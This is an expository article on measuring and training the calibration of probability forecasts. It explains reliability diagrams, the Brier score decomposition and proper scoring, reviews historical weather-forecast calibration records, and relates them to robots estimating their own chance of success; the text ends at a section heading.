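# Calibration of weather forecasters, training by feedback, and what they suggest for robot self-assessment

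## What calibration is and how to measure it

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days she gives a 70% chance of rain, about 20% of the days she gives a 20% chance, and so on for every probability she uses. Meteorologists call this property reliability and have published figures on it since 1906. Psychologists have looked for it in students answering quiz questions and clinicians reading personality tests, but mostly have not found it. Roboticists now want robots to be calibrated when they estimate their chances of success before acting.

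Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain today, and a robot arm's software gives a 70% chance that the arm will lift a mug successfully. The robot's number is a self-assessment, which is a robot's estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or is succeeding, at a task. If the day stays dry and the mug slips, neither result refutes the estimate, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips's (1976) review of the early research, *Calibration of Probabilities*, starts from the view that a probability is a degree of belief, so there is no correct value in the world to compare it with. No single probability can therefore be called wrong, but a set of them can. If a judge gives 70% to each of 10,000 independent propositions and only 25 prove true, the judge's probabilities are at fault.

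The harm done by a calibration error depends on the decision the estimate is used to make. Lichtenstein and colleagues imagine a doctor choosing between two treatments, where treatment A is the better choice once the chance that the patient has condition A reaches 40%. A doctor who says 45% when her past record warrants only 35% picks the wrong treatment. A robot that asks for human help whenever its estimate drops below a set value has a similar threshold. A ten-point error makes no difference when the estimate is far from the threshold, and Lichtenstein and colleagues concede that in most real decisions even fairly large errors have little effect on the expected gain.

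Calibration is only part of what a user wants. In a town where it rains on 40% of days, a forecaster who says 40% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The 40% is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, which meteorologists call the climatological frequency. Resolution is how far the outcome frequencies for different stated probabilities depart from the base rate. Psychologists measure the same ability under the name discrimination. The forecaster who always says 40% has no resolution because she gives every day the same probability.

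### The calibration curve

The standard way to show calibration is a plot that meteorologists call a reliability diagram. To make one, an investigator collects many stated probabilities for events whose outcomes are known or soon will be, and groups them into ranges, such as 60% to 69%. For each range, she calculates the share of events that happened and plots it against the average stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal.

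The rest of the arithmetic uses a small invented record. On 50 days a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain, and it rains on 10 of them. On another 50 days she gives a 70% chance, and it rains on 30. Her calibration curve has two points. The first is on the diagonal, because it rained on 20% of the days when she said 20%. The second is below the diagonal, because it rained on only 60% of the days when she said 70%.

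Points can depart from the diagonal in different patterns, whose names are easy to confuse. Over-forecasting means giving an event higher probabilities than its frequency warrants. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot 1,095 rain forecasts that Williams collected from eight forecasters in Salt Lake City in 1951, and the stated chances are too high across most of the scale. They suspect the forecasters were hedging, since the public is more forgiving when forecast rain doesn't come than when rain comes without warning. Overconfidence means stating more certainty in one's answers than their accuracy warrants, and underconfidence means stating less. In 4,138 rain forecasts that Root reported in 1962, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high, so the forecasters were overconfident about both dry and wet days.

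A forecaster can over-forecast rain and still be underconfident. If she says 40% on days when rain comes only 20% of the time, she overstates the chance of rain. Her forecast also implies a 60% chance of a dry day, when 80% of those days are dry, so she is less confident of dry weather than she should be.

Psychologists often let people choose the answer, which complicates the measurement. In the half-range method, a person picks whichever of two answers seems more likely, then states a probability between 50% and 100% that the choice is right. The event being judged is "my answer is correct", so a curve below the diagonal directly indicates overconfidence. In the full-range method, the person gives the probability, from 0 to 100%, that a particular statement is true, as a forecaster does for rain.

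### The Brier score and its parts

A calibration curve shows where a forecaster's probabilities are off, but it does not rank two forecasters. Most researchers rank them with a score that Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all forecasts, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster scores zero only by saying 100% before every event and 0% before every non-event. Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones.

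| Stated chance | Days | Rainy days | Share with rain | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% | 10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2² = 8.0 |
| 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | 30 × 0.3² + 20 × 0.7² = 12.5 |

The total is 20.5 over 100 days, a Brier score of 0.205. On its own the figure says little, since it mixes the forecaster's calibration with her resolution and with the difficulty of the place. Allan Murphy separated the three in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Let b be the base rate and N the number of forecasts, and let f be the share of events that happened among the n occasions on which the forecaster stated p. Then:

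Brier score = b(1 − b) + (1/N) Σ n(p − f)² − (1/N) Σ n(f − b)²

with the sums running over the different values of p. The first term is the uncertainty of the events, the second is the calibration error and the third is the resolution, which counts in the forecaster's favour.

The formula can be derived in two steps. Within one category, the average squared error equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f), the squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency plus the variance of the outcomes around that frequency. Averaged over all days, f(1 − f) is the variance within categories, which equals the total variance b(1 − b) minus the variance between categories, called the resolution. Yates (1982) points out in *External Correspondence* that the meteorologist Sanders had taken the first step in 1963 and that Murphy's version adds the second, which separates out b(1 − b), the part determined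 by the weather.

In the 100-day record it rains on 40 days, so the uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The calibration error is ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² + ½ × (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.005. The resolution is ½ × (0.2 − 0.4)² + ½ × (0.6 − 0.4)² = 0.04. The Brier score is the uncertainty plus the calibration error minus the resolution, or 0.24 + 0.005 − 0.04 = 0.205.

The forecaster who says 40% every day has no calibration error and no resolution, and she scores 0.24. She is better calibrated than the other forecaster, but her forecasts are worse overall. Her score still takes some skill, because she has to know the base rate, b. Yates shows that anyone who always states a constant c scores b(1 − b) + (c − b)², so always saying 20% in this town would get a worse score of 0.28. In a field such as loan defaults, a layperson would not know the base rate.

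Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the terms through recalibration. Suppose someone recalibrates the past forecasts by replacing every 70% with 60%, the frequency with which the event actually followed those forecasts. The score improves from 0.205 to 0.200, and the difference of 0.005 is the calibration error. The resolution is the difference between the constant forecaster's score and the recalibrated score, 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. Relabelling forecasts in this way cannot increase the resolution. Zhu and Ebert, in a note on verification methods, write that statistics can always correct reliability, at least in principle, but cannot give a forecaster resolution that she lacks.

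The same pattern occurs in real forecasts. *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* (Brown, 2002) analyzes two sets of forecasts of icing on aircraft near large American cities. The outlooks, issued 12 to 18 hours ahead, were almost free of bias. The short-term forecasts, issued 1 to 8 hours ahead, were 11 percentage points too high on average, and when forecasters said 50%, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. Yet the short-term forecasts had the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21. Their calibration error was larger (0.02 against 0.01), but so was their resolution (0.07 against 0.05), and icing was slightly easier to forecast in that set (an uncertainty of 0.23 against 0.25).

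Comparisons of Brier scores across places or tasks need to account for differences in the base rate. Yates gives a hypothetical example of two diagnosticians, one with a score of 0.13 and the other with 0.23, where lower is better. Only 10% of the first diagnostician's patients had the disease, against 45% of the second's. The first would have scored 0.09 by always stating her base rate, so her judgments did worse than a constant forecast. The second would have scored 0.2475 that way, so his judgments did better. The same correction is needed when comparing the self-assessments of a robot that lifts boxes and one that folds shirts.

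Researchers also summarize the curve by averaging the absolute difference between p and f across categories, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. For the 100-day record this is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.10 = 0.05, an average gap of five percentage points. In machine learning this measure is called the expected calibration error. The psychologist Oskamp used the same formula in 1962, when he asked students and clinicians to judge from personality profiles whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. The measure is easier to interpret than a squared error, but it ignores resolution, so the constant forecaster scores zero, the best possible value. It also doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low.

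The average stated probability minus the overall frequency gives the direction of the error. The 100-day forecaster gives an average probability of 45% and gets rain on 40% of days, an over-forecast of five percentage points. Forecasts that are too high can cancel out forecasts that are too low in this average. Oskamp's undergraduates were 78% confident on average in their first session and 70% correct. But on the easy profiles, all three of his groups were underconfident, with 87% correct and a mean confidence of 83%.

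### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Brier worried that a forecaster who knows how forecasts are scored may find it easier to work out which statement will score well than to predict the weather, and so start "playing the system". A three-line proof shows that his score removes this incentive.

Suppose that the forecaster really believes the chance of rain to be q but says p. By her own lights she will be scored (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q. Her expected score is

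q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change q(1 − q). The other part is a square, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so stating anything but her real belief makes her expected score worse. Shading her forecast by 10 points worsens it by 0.01, and shading by 20 points worsens it by 0.04. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if reporting anything other than one's real belief always worsens the expected score.

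Some plausible alternatives fail to make honesty the forecaster's single best strategy. If the penalty were the plain distance between p and y, a forecaster who believes 70% would expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for saying so and only 0.30 for saying 100%, which would train her to exaggerate. Counting a forecast as right whenever it falls on the correct side of 50% does less harm, because it does not punish honesty, but it gives 51% the same score as 99%. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, therefore class it as proper but not strictly proper. Rewarding low calibration error alone would be the worst choice for a training programme, because a forecaster could earn the reward by repeating the base rate every day. There is even a theorem that a forecaster can reach calibration with no knowledge of the subject.

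The proof covers only the forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who also expects complaints if she fails to warn of a storm has a reason to say 40% when she believes 30%.

### How much of a gap is chance

On the 50 days when the 100-day forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 60% of the time. That gap could be due to chance, so it may not be a reason for her to lower her numbers. If the true chance of rain on each of those days were 70%, the share of rainy days would vary from one such record to the next with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The 10-point gap is therefore about 1.5 standard errors. A forecaster whose 70% was exactly right would miss by at least 10 points in either direction about one time in six.

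Fifty forecasts in one category are therefore too few to distinguish a ten-point error from chance. About 84 forecasts are needed for a ten-point gap to be two standard errors from zero, and about 336 for a five-point gap. These figures assume independent outcomes, which may not hold in either running example, because rainy days tend to cluster and a robot's twenty attempts at the same mug under the same lamp are not twenty separate tests.

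Chance is a worse problem for the summary measures, because squared and absolute gaps are never negative, so errors due to luck do not average out. With 50 days at 20% and 50 at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a measured calibration error of (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.0037. The record above shows 0.005. On the absolute measure, she should expect about 0.05, which matches the record to two decimal places. These 100 days therefore provide hardly any evidence that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

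Finer categories make the problem worse. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread the same 100 forecasts evenly over ten values from 5% to 95%, her expected calibration error would rise to about 0.017. Sampling also exaggerates the benefit of recalibration, because a correction fitted to one season's chance variation will not carry over to the next. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts through decomposition of the empirical score* finds that the decomposition, when computed from a sample, gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could reach.

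Coarse categories have the opposite fault, because they can make poor calibration look good. If events forecast at 60% happen 80% of the time and events forecast at 80% happen 60% of the time, a bin with equal numbers of each has an average forecast of 70% and an observed frequency of 70%. A forecaster who uses only multiples of 10% hardly has to choose bins, but software does, because it may produce a different number every time. Murphy's split is also exact only when forecasts are grouped by the exact values issued. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that binned forecasts need two more terms for the variation inside each bin. In their 4,928 forecasts of sea temperature, the usual three terms gave a total up to 25% above the true score when there were few bins.

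The curve in the diagram can also depend on the bins. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, over a single season using 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different curves. Their solution is to determine the bins from the data, assuming that the observed frequency should never fall as the stated probability rises. Wherever the frequency does fall, their method merges neighbouring values until the curve no longer does.

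Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, offer a simpler safeguard that works with any binning. They assume the stated probabilities are correct, use resampling to find how much the points would vary by chance, and draw that range as a bar on the diagram. For 50 forecasts of 70%, a 90% bar runs from 60% to 80%, so the observed 60% is at its lower end.

Researchers with too little data from each person often pool answers from several people. Lichtenstein and colleagues object that calibration is a property of individuals. If one person is right 60% of the time when they say 70%, and another is right 80% of the time, the pair together look perfectly calibrated. Pooling also adds less information than it appears to. A hundred students who answer the same ten questions produce a thousand answers but only ten outcomes, and a few trick questions, such as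 whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia, can make the whole group look overconfident.

Pooling results over tasks hides miscalibration as much as pooling over people does. In 1960 Clarke had five listeners identify words through noise and rate their confidence. All five looked well calibrated when he averaged over the words, but they tended to be overconfident about words that were hard to hear and underconfident about easy ones.

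### Forecasts of quantities

Many forecasts concern an amount rather than an event, such as tomorrow's high temperature or the number of seconds a robot will need to clear a table. The forecaster then states an interval and the probability that the true value will fall inside it. The usual way to get an interval is to ask the forecaster for fractiles. Her .25 fractile is the number she thinks the true value has a 25% chance of falling below, so the range between her .25 and .75 fractiles should contain the true value half the time.

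Coverage is the share of a forecaster's intervals that contain the true value. Over many intervals, a calibrated forecaster's coverage equals the stated probability. Psychologists report two related measures. The interquartile index is the percentage of true values that fall between the .25 and .75 fractiles, and it should be 50. The surprise index is the percentage that fall outside the most extreme fractiles; if those are .01 and .99, it should be 2. Lichtenstein and colleagues tabulate 1,670 distributions that Alpert and Raiffa collected in 1969, mainly from Harvard Business School students, before giving them any training. The interquartile index was 33 and the surprise index was 39. The intervals were far too narrow, which is how overconfidence appears in estimates of quantities.

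Coverage needs to be read as cautiously as the curve. Fifty 98% intervals should miss the true value once on average, but a calibrated forecaster will still see three or more misses about 8% of the time. Misses above and below the intervals need separate counts, because the intervals can be poorly calibrated at only one end. In temperature and rainfall forecasts that Staël von Holstein reported in 1971, most of the error was in the lower tail, where 25% of the true values fell instead of the expected 7%. The upper tail also held 25%, but its expected share was 21%.

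A forecaster can also raise coverage by widening the intervals. An interval from −60 to 60 °C will contain tomorrow's high almost anywhere, but it is as uninformative as the daily 40% forecast. Meteorologists judge coverage and width together with the continuous ranked probability score, which applies the Brier score to every possible threshold and adds up the results. For each threshold, it squares the difference between the stated probability that the quantity will stay below that threshold and the outcome, which is 1 if the quantity stayed below and 0 if it did not.

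### Learning from the record

Three kinds of feedback can help a forecaster improve. Outcome feedback is what happened, or which answer was right, in each case. Performance feedback is a summary of how her stated probabilities compared with the results over many cases, such as her calibration curve. Environmental feedback is information about the task itself, such as which cues predict the event.

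Oskamp used all of these in one experiment. He split 28 undergraduates into two groups and had them judge the same 200 hospital profiles a second time. One group learned four simple rules for reading a profile (environmental feedback) and for a while heard after every ten profiles which answers had been right (outcome feedback). They also saw their percentage correct. The other group saw their calibration curve, score and rank after every 50 profiles, and the experimenter discussed with them how to do better. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.17 to 0.10 in the first group and from 0.15 to 0.11 in the second.

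The two groups' calibration improved for different reasons. The students with the rules became more accurate, from 67% to 73%, and stayed just as confident. The students with the curves became less confident, from 78% to 74%, and no more accurate. A calibration measure alone would not have shown this difference, so it is worth reporting accuracy or resolution beside it. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) later compared performance feedback with environmental feedback in an experiment.

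Oskamp's students saw the same profiles twice, so their gains don't measure transfer, which is improvement on questions or tasks that were not part of the training. An experimenter has to use new material to measure transfer.

A predictor may also face distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which it was trained or calibrated and those in which it is used. For example, a robot arm with a good record on dry mugs in a laboratory may have to handle wet glasses in a kitchen, or a forecaster may move from the desert to the coast. In 1976, Lichtenstein and colleagues wrote that anyone who corrects experts' probabilities from their past results must be quite confident that real-world cases are as difficult as the ones used to make the correction. Even a small change may make a calibrated predictor overconfident. Clarke's listeners were calibrated over a set of five words, but the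 same listeners would have been overconfident on a test of only the hard ones.

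## How well calibrated weather forecasters have been

In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, argued that every weather prediction should carry a number showing the forecaster's confidence in it. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results he published for 1,951 such predictions. Those he marked 5 ("almost certain to be verified") came true 98.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for those he marked 4 ("normal probability") and 78.7% for those he marked 3 ("doubtful").

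Cooke's grades had resolution, because his predictions failed more often with each step down. It is harder to say whether they were calibrated, because a 4 or a 3 stood for a phrase, not a percentage. A farmer who read "doubtful" as an even chance would have underrated predictions that came true nearly four times in five. Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, notes that parts of the case for treating forecast uncertainty explicitly had appeared before Cooke, though meteorologists long regarded him as the first to do so.

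In 1920, Hallenbeck described rain forecasts "in percentages of probability" that the US Weather Bureau's office in Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing for the Pecos Valley, according to Stallard's *An Experiment in Probability Precipitation Forecasting*. Anyone who keeps count can check such percentages against how often it rains, but a word like "chance" is too vague to check this way. Stallard mentions that some forecasters used it to mean 50% and others to mean less than 20%.

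### Early trials

Frederick Sanders collected a much larger set of forecasts from students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 1958 report covers 12,635 predictions, all in multiples of 10%, about wind, gusts, temperature, cloud, visibility, rain and thunderstorms. Lichtenstein and colleagues rate these forecasts as better calibrated than those in several later experiments with professionals. The students were forecasting for a laboratory programme and had no public to please, so they had little reason to report probabilities they didn't believe. Because a single curve combines so many kinds of event, overestimates for some could cancel out underestimates for others.

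The local trials with professionals had mixed results. The Salt Lake City forecasters overstated the chance of rain, perhaps as a hedge against complaints. In the San Francisco forecasts that Root studied over four winters, the low probabilities were too low. Hedging doesn't explain this, because a forecaster who feared blame for unannounced rain would raise the low probabilities first. Root's forecasters seem to have overestimated how well they could tell wet days from dry ones.

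The measured calibration of rain forecasts in Hartford, Connecticut, depended on whether traces of less than 0.01 inch counted as rain. Winkler and Murphy examined a year of these forecasts, 3,174 for six-hour periods and 2,936 for twelve-hour periods, but did not know for certain whether the forecasters had meant to count traces. If traces counted, the six-hour forecasts were very well calibrated and the twelve-hour probabilities were too low. If traces did not count, the six-hour probabilities were too high and the twelve-hour forecasts were very well calibrated.

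The Philadelphia office avoided this problem in a two-year trial that began in February 1963. Four times a day, the forecaster on duty estimated the chance of measurable precipitation at the airport for each coming period, usually twelve hours long. The table, based on Stallard's counts, shows how often precipitation followed. Some counts end in a half because Stallard split forecasts of 15% and 25% equally between the neighbouring categories.

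| Stated chance | 12–24 hours ahead | 24–36 hours ahead | 36–48 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 89% of 18 | – | – |
| 90% | 83% of 41 | 80% of 15 | 0 of 1 |
| 80% | 80% of 35 | 84% of 19 | 2 of 2 |
| 70% | 69% of 32 | 69% of 29 | 7 of 10 |
| 60% | 61% of 61 | 50% of 70 | 52% of 27 |
| 50% | 52% of 23 | 54% of 24 | 31% of 16 |
| 40% | 37% of 49 | 44% of 55 | 33% of 30 |
| 30% | 33% of 67.5 | 34% of 70 | 34% of 46 |
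| 20% | 19% of 157 | 25% of 196.5 | 21% of 123.5 |
| 10% | 10% of 197.5 | 11% of 303.5 | 16% of 190.5 |
| Under 10% | 3% of 781 | 5% of 680 | 7% of 285 |

The forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead are about as well calibrated as a record of this size can show. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of one percentage point. Most categories contain so few forecasts that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect an average gap of nearly two points by chance. The forecasters also used the whole scale, with more than half of their forecasts below 10% and more than a hundred at 70% or higher.

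### The nationwide programme

In 1965 the Weather Bureau, now the National Weather Service, began giving the public a probability of precipitation across the country, meaning the chance of measurable rain or snow at a point in a given period. From April 1967 to March 1968 the bureau collected these forecasts from sites nationwide. Lichtenstein and colleagues plot about a quarter of them, and each curve covers more than 16,800 forecasts. The average gap between the stated chance and how often precipitation occurred was three percentage points for the first period after issue and five for the third.

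In samples of this size, chance would produce a gap of only about one point, or somewhat more because neighbouring stations share the same storms. The remaining error is probably real, but few users would notice it.

Other data from the same period look worse. Murphy and Winkler collected 7,188 rain probabilities in Great Falls, Montana, and Seattle for an experiment with guidance forecasts, which a model computes and the forecaster sees beforehand. The collected probabilities were too high across the range. Allan Murphy told Lichtenstein and colleagues in 1976 that he considered the bureau's national figures more representative. He said that forecasters had gained experience with probabilities over the years, and that the national forecasts came from their real work, while some of the other data came from experiments or from events that forecasters don't usually give probabilities for.

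That was one expert's opinion, and the two reasons are hard to separate. Still, forecasters have the strongest motive to shade their numbers when the public will read them, yet the national forecasts, which were public, were among the best calibrated. This suggests that fear of complaints was not distorting rain forecasts everywhere.

National averages cannot show whether each forecaster was calibrated. An early bureau report, *Verification of Operational Probability of Precipitation Forecasts, April 1966-March 1967*, scores the first full year of public probability forecasts in the western states. It gives figures for whole stations but not for individual forecasters.

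Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed operational and experimental results and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for both. In a later review, *Probability forecasting in meteorology* (1984), they reported that only meteorology had very large sets of probability forecasts that researchers had evaluated in detail, which is why the evidence on calibration rests on weather more than on any other field. Carter and Polger (1986), in *A 20-Year Summary of National Weather Service Verification Results*, found that the skill of official rain probabilities had risen significantly since 1966 in every season and at every lead time they examined. Skill here means the improvement over a forecaster who always states the climatological frequency, so it reflects resolution as well as calibration.

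### Temperature ranges in Denver

When Alpert and Raiffa asked business students for ranges, the students made them far too narrow. In *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974), Murphy and Winkler tested whether weather forecasters would also make their ranges too narrow. Four forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Denver took part between August 1972 and March 1973. On average, they had 26 years of forecasting experience and had been giving probabilities for nearly six years.

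Two of the forecasters set their ranges by making a series of 50-50 judgments. Each first named a temperature that he thought the actual high or low was equally likely to be above or below. He then split the lower half into two equally likely parts, split the lowest part again, and did the same for the upper half. The five temperatures gave him a range with a 50% chance of containing the actual temperature and a wider one with a 75% chance. Finally, he checked whether he really thought the temperature was as likely to fall inside the narrower range as outside it.

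Over 132 forecasts, the 50% ranges contained the temperature 45.5% of the time and the 75% ranges 73.5% of the time. Both figures are well within what chance would produce for a calibrated forecaster. The ranges were also informative, as the 50% ranges averaged 6.2 °F wide, while equivalent ranges based on the previous five years of Denver temperatures averaged 14.8 °F and were less reliable.

The other two forecasters started with the same middle value, then gave the chance that the temperature would fall within a range of fixed width around it. They gave the 5 °F ranges an average chance of 60%, but the temperature fell inside 46% of the time. They gave the 9 °F ranges an average chance of 80%, but the temperature fell inside 66% of the time. With 122 forecasts of each width, these 14-point gaps are more than three standard errors from zero, so the forecasters were clearly overconfident.

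The contrast could be due to the way the question was asked or to differences between the forecasters. Even bets may be easier to judge than the probability of a range someone else has chosen, but only two forecasters used each method, and none used both. Even two forecasters using the same method differed widely. One's 50% ranges contained the temperature 37.5% of the time, and the other's 52.9%. Shading probably doesn't explain any of these errors, because the forecasters gave the ranges for the experiment and issued their usual forecasts to the public.

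Some of the error in Denver arose because nights were warmer during the experiment than in the previous five years. The actual low was above the forecasters' 50% range 38% of the time, instead of the expected 25%. Ranges based on past temperatures were also too low. Seasonal outlooks have had the same problem on a larger scale as the climate has warmed.

### Looking further ahead

Forecasting gets harder with lead time, but calibration need not get worse. Bickel and Kim point out in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* that a stated chance should match the frequency whether the forecast is for the next hour or the next year. A forecaster who knows less can keep her forecasts calibrated by moving them towards the base rate, though this reduces their resolution.

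The Philadelphia forecasters came fairly close to this. Their average calibration gap grew from one percentage point for forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead to three at 24 to 36 hours and four at 36 to 48. Their skill, measured as improvement over the climatological frequency, fell much faster. Stallard put it at 41%, then 33%, then 5%. Recalculating the scores from his counts gives a steadier decline, from 40% to 24% to 11%. In both cases, most of the loss was in resolution.

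The smaller loss of calibration arose because forecasters kept their probabilities too far apart. In forecasts for 36 to 48 hours ahead, it rained about a third of the time whether the forecaster had said 30%, 40% or 50%. Stallard concluded that at this range the average forecaster could not make ten-point distinctions above 40%, and he recommended 20-point steps for most of the scale. Coarser steps lose little information if the forecaster cannot tell the finer ones apart.

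Part of the apparent lack of resolution came from how rain was measured. A shower may wet one tenth of an area and miss the airport gauge. For five months Stallard also checked the forecasts against ten stations between Baltimore and Newark, and the improvement over climatology rose from 40% to 55%. The extra stations may not account for the whole increase, because he also changed the amount of rain that counted.

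In Denver, the forecasters using even bets barely widened their 50% ranges for the later period, from an average of 6.1 °F about 12 hours ahead to 6.4 °F about 24 hours ahead. The 24-hour ranges contained the temperature only 39% of the time. With just 66 of these forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would miss by that much about one time in ten, so the evidence is only suggestive. But it is consistent with the results from Philadelphia, where forecasters also lost skill when forecasting further ahead and did not fully allow for the loss.

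### Rare events

Calibration is hardest to establish for the events people most want to be warned about. In 1884 J. P. Finley reported that more than 95% of his experimental tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States had been correct, as Murphy recounts in *The Finley Affair* (1996). Finley forecast only yes or no, without probabilities. If a tornado occurs in 2% of cases, someone who always says "no tornado" is right 98% of the time, so a high percentage of correct forecasts is almost no evidence of skill for such rare events.

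Using probabilities removes that difficulty, but there are still too few cases. If a forecaster gives severe storms a 2% chance when the true figure is 4%, it takes about 200 such forecasts for the gap to reach two standard errors. At ten forecasts a year, that takes twenty years, by which time the models, the instruments and perhaps the forecaster will have changed. Investigators can get enough cases by pooling the forecasts of a whole country, but then they can't tell which forecasters are calibrated.

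The lowest rain probabilities in Philadelphia were too low. For 24 to 36 hours ahead, the forecasters gave 680 periods a chance below 10%, with an average of 3%. That implies about 20 wet periods, but there were 36. The error is only about two percentage points on a calibration curve and hardly affects the Brier score, but it could matter to someone using the forecasts. A contractor who postpones pouring concrete whenever the chance of rain exceeds 4% would have gone ahead at the average forecast of 3%, although about 5% of these periods were wet. Forecasters afraid of complaints would have given probabilities that were too high, so a better explanation is that they lacked skill and did not allow for it, which also affected their forecasts further ahead.

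### The Weather Channel

Bickel and Kim studied The Weather Channel, a commercial American cable network and website with a very large audience. It publishes a chance of rain for each of the next ten days. Bickel and Kim recorded its forecasts every morning from November 2004 to January 2006 for one place in each state. They kept the 42 places with a weather station within ten miles, which left 169,163 forecasts of daytime rain.

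| Days ahead | Average stated chance | Share with rain | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.2% | 18.0% | 35.9% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 21.2% | 32.4% |
| 3 | 24.2% | 21.1% | 16.1% |
| 6 | 23.1% | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 19.8% | 21.2% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 26.5% | 21.3% | −12.0% |
| 9 | 23.0% | 20.9% | −8.2% |

The same-day forecasts had the most skill, but on average they overstated the chance of rain by five percentage points. Nearly all of the miscalibration was in the low forecasts. The Weather Channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, more often than any other figure, and it rained on 5.5% of them. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were calibrated well enough for users to take at face value.

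A forecaster who can pick out a group of days with a 5.5% chance of rain has useful knowledge, so lack of skill cannot explain a forecast of 20% for those days. Changing every same-day 20% forecast to 5.5% would improve the Brier score from 0.095 to about 0.089.

The company's definition of the chance of rain does not explain it either. The Weather Channel used the highest chance of rain in any single hour as the chance for the whole twelve-hour day. The chance of rain at some time during the day is at least as high as the chance in the wettest hour, so this rule, if it had any effect, should have made the forecasts too low.

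One possible explanation is that the forecasters feared complaints, as Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected of those in Salt Lake City. That motive would be strongest for low probabilities, where the errors are.

Bickel and Kim favour a more mundane cause, the editing software. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told them that its forecasters changed the probability indirectly, by editing the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". A program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying weather variables that would fit the new description. Any chance up to 29% counted as dry, so the program seems to have treated all the low probabilities as nearly equivalent. This would also help explain why same-day forecasts of 10% were only about half as common as forecasts of 20%.

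The seasonal pattern fits the software explanation fairly well. From April to September, the same-day forecasts averaged 26% and it rained 18% of the time. In the cooler months the error was only three points. Summer showers are harder to predict, and skill was about half as high, but difficulty alone should push forecasts towards the base rate, not above it. "Isolated thunder" is presumably a common edit in summer. But a commercial motive and a clumsy program could produce the same curve, and telling them apart would require the computer's figure for each day before the edit.

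The forecasts for eight and nine days ahead have a different fault. They were essentially computer output, because The Weather Channel's staff rarely edited anything beyond six days. Eight days ahead, the computer gave a 60% chance of rain on nearly a quarter of occasions and a 50% chance on fewer than one in a hundred. Nine days ahead, it rained between 12% and 32% of the time whatever the stated probability, so forecasts of 0% or 60% were too extreme. The negative skill in the table means that users would have done better with the base rate.

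Bickel and Kim quote Murphy and Winkler's 1977 figure for a sample of National Weather Service forecasts, an average skill of about 31% over all lead times. They also cite the pair's 1992 study, where same-day skill was 57% in the cool season and 37% in the warm season. The Weather Channel's figures were 44% and 23%. The samples come from different places and decades, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that the commercial forecasts had caught up.

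### How much of the forecast is human

The Weather Channel data end in January 2006, and every other record described here is older. None of them measures the calibration of the rain, severe-storm or hurricane probabilities that official forecasters issue in 2026, or the share of human judgment in them. Murphy and Winkler report that by 1974 National Weather Service forecasters were routinely receiving computed probabilities for a variety of weather variables, so even the early figures do not reflect human judgment alone. Good calibration in an official forecast from that period may be due to the forecaster's skill, the model's accuracy, or the forecaster's judgment about when to leave the model's probability unchanged.

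Dallavalle (2004), who compares official forecasts with the guidance, notes that both improved significantly over the long term in Carter and Polger's data. Some of the forecasters' improvement may therefore have come from the guidance.

The forecasts that The Weather Channel's staff edited were much better than the ones they left alone, and Bickel and Kim therefore credit the staff with adding considerable skill. But the edited forecasts were also for nearer days, which are easier to predict. A fairer test would compare forecasts for the same day before and after a forecaster edits the computer's figure, or before and after she sees it. Murphy and Winkler made the second kind of comparison possible in Great Falls and Seattle, where each forecaster gave a probability of rain for the next day, looked at the computer's guidance and then gave another.

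## Which working conditions make forecasters calibrated

Weather forecasters work under conditions that students answering quiz questions lack. They find out within a day or two whether it rained, and they forecast the same kind of event hundreds of times a year. A computer often gives them a probability to start from, and their employer scores their forecasts. Any of these conditions could explain why their rain forecasts are calibrated, and someone who wants calibrated forecasts in another job needs to know which conditions to reproduce.

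### Guidance forecasts

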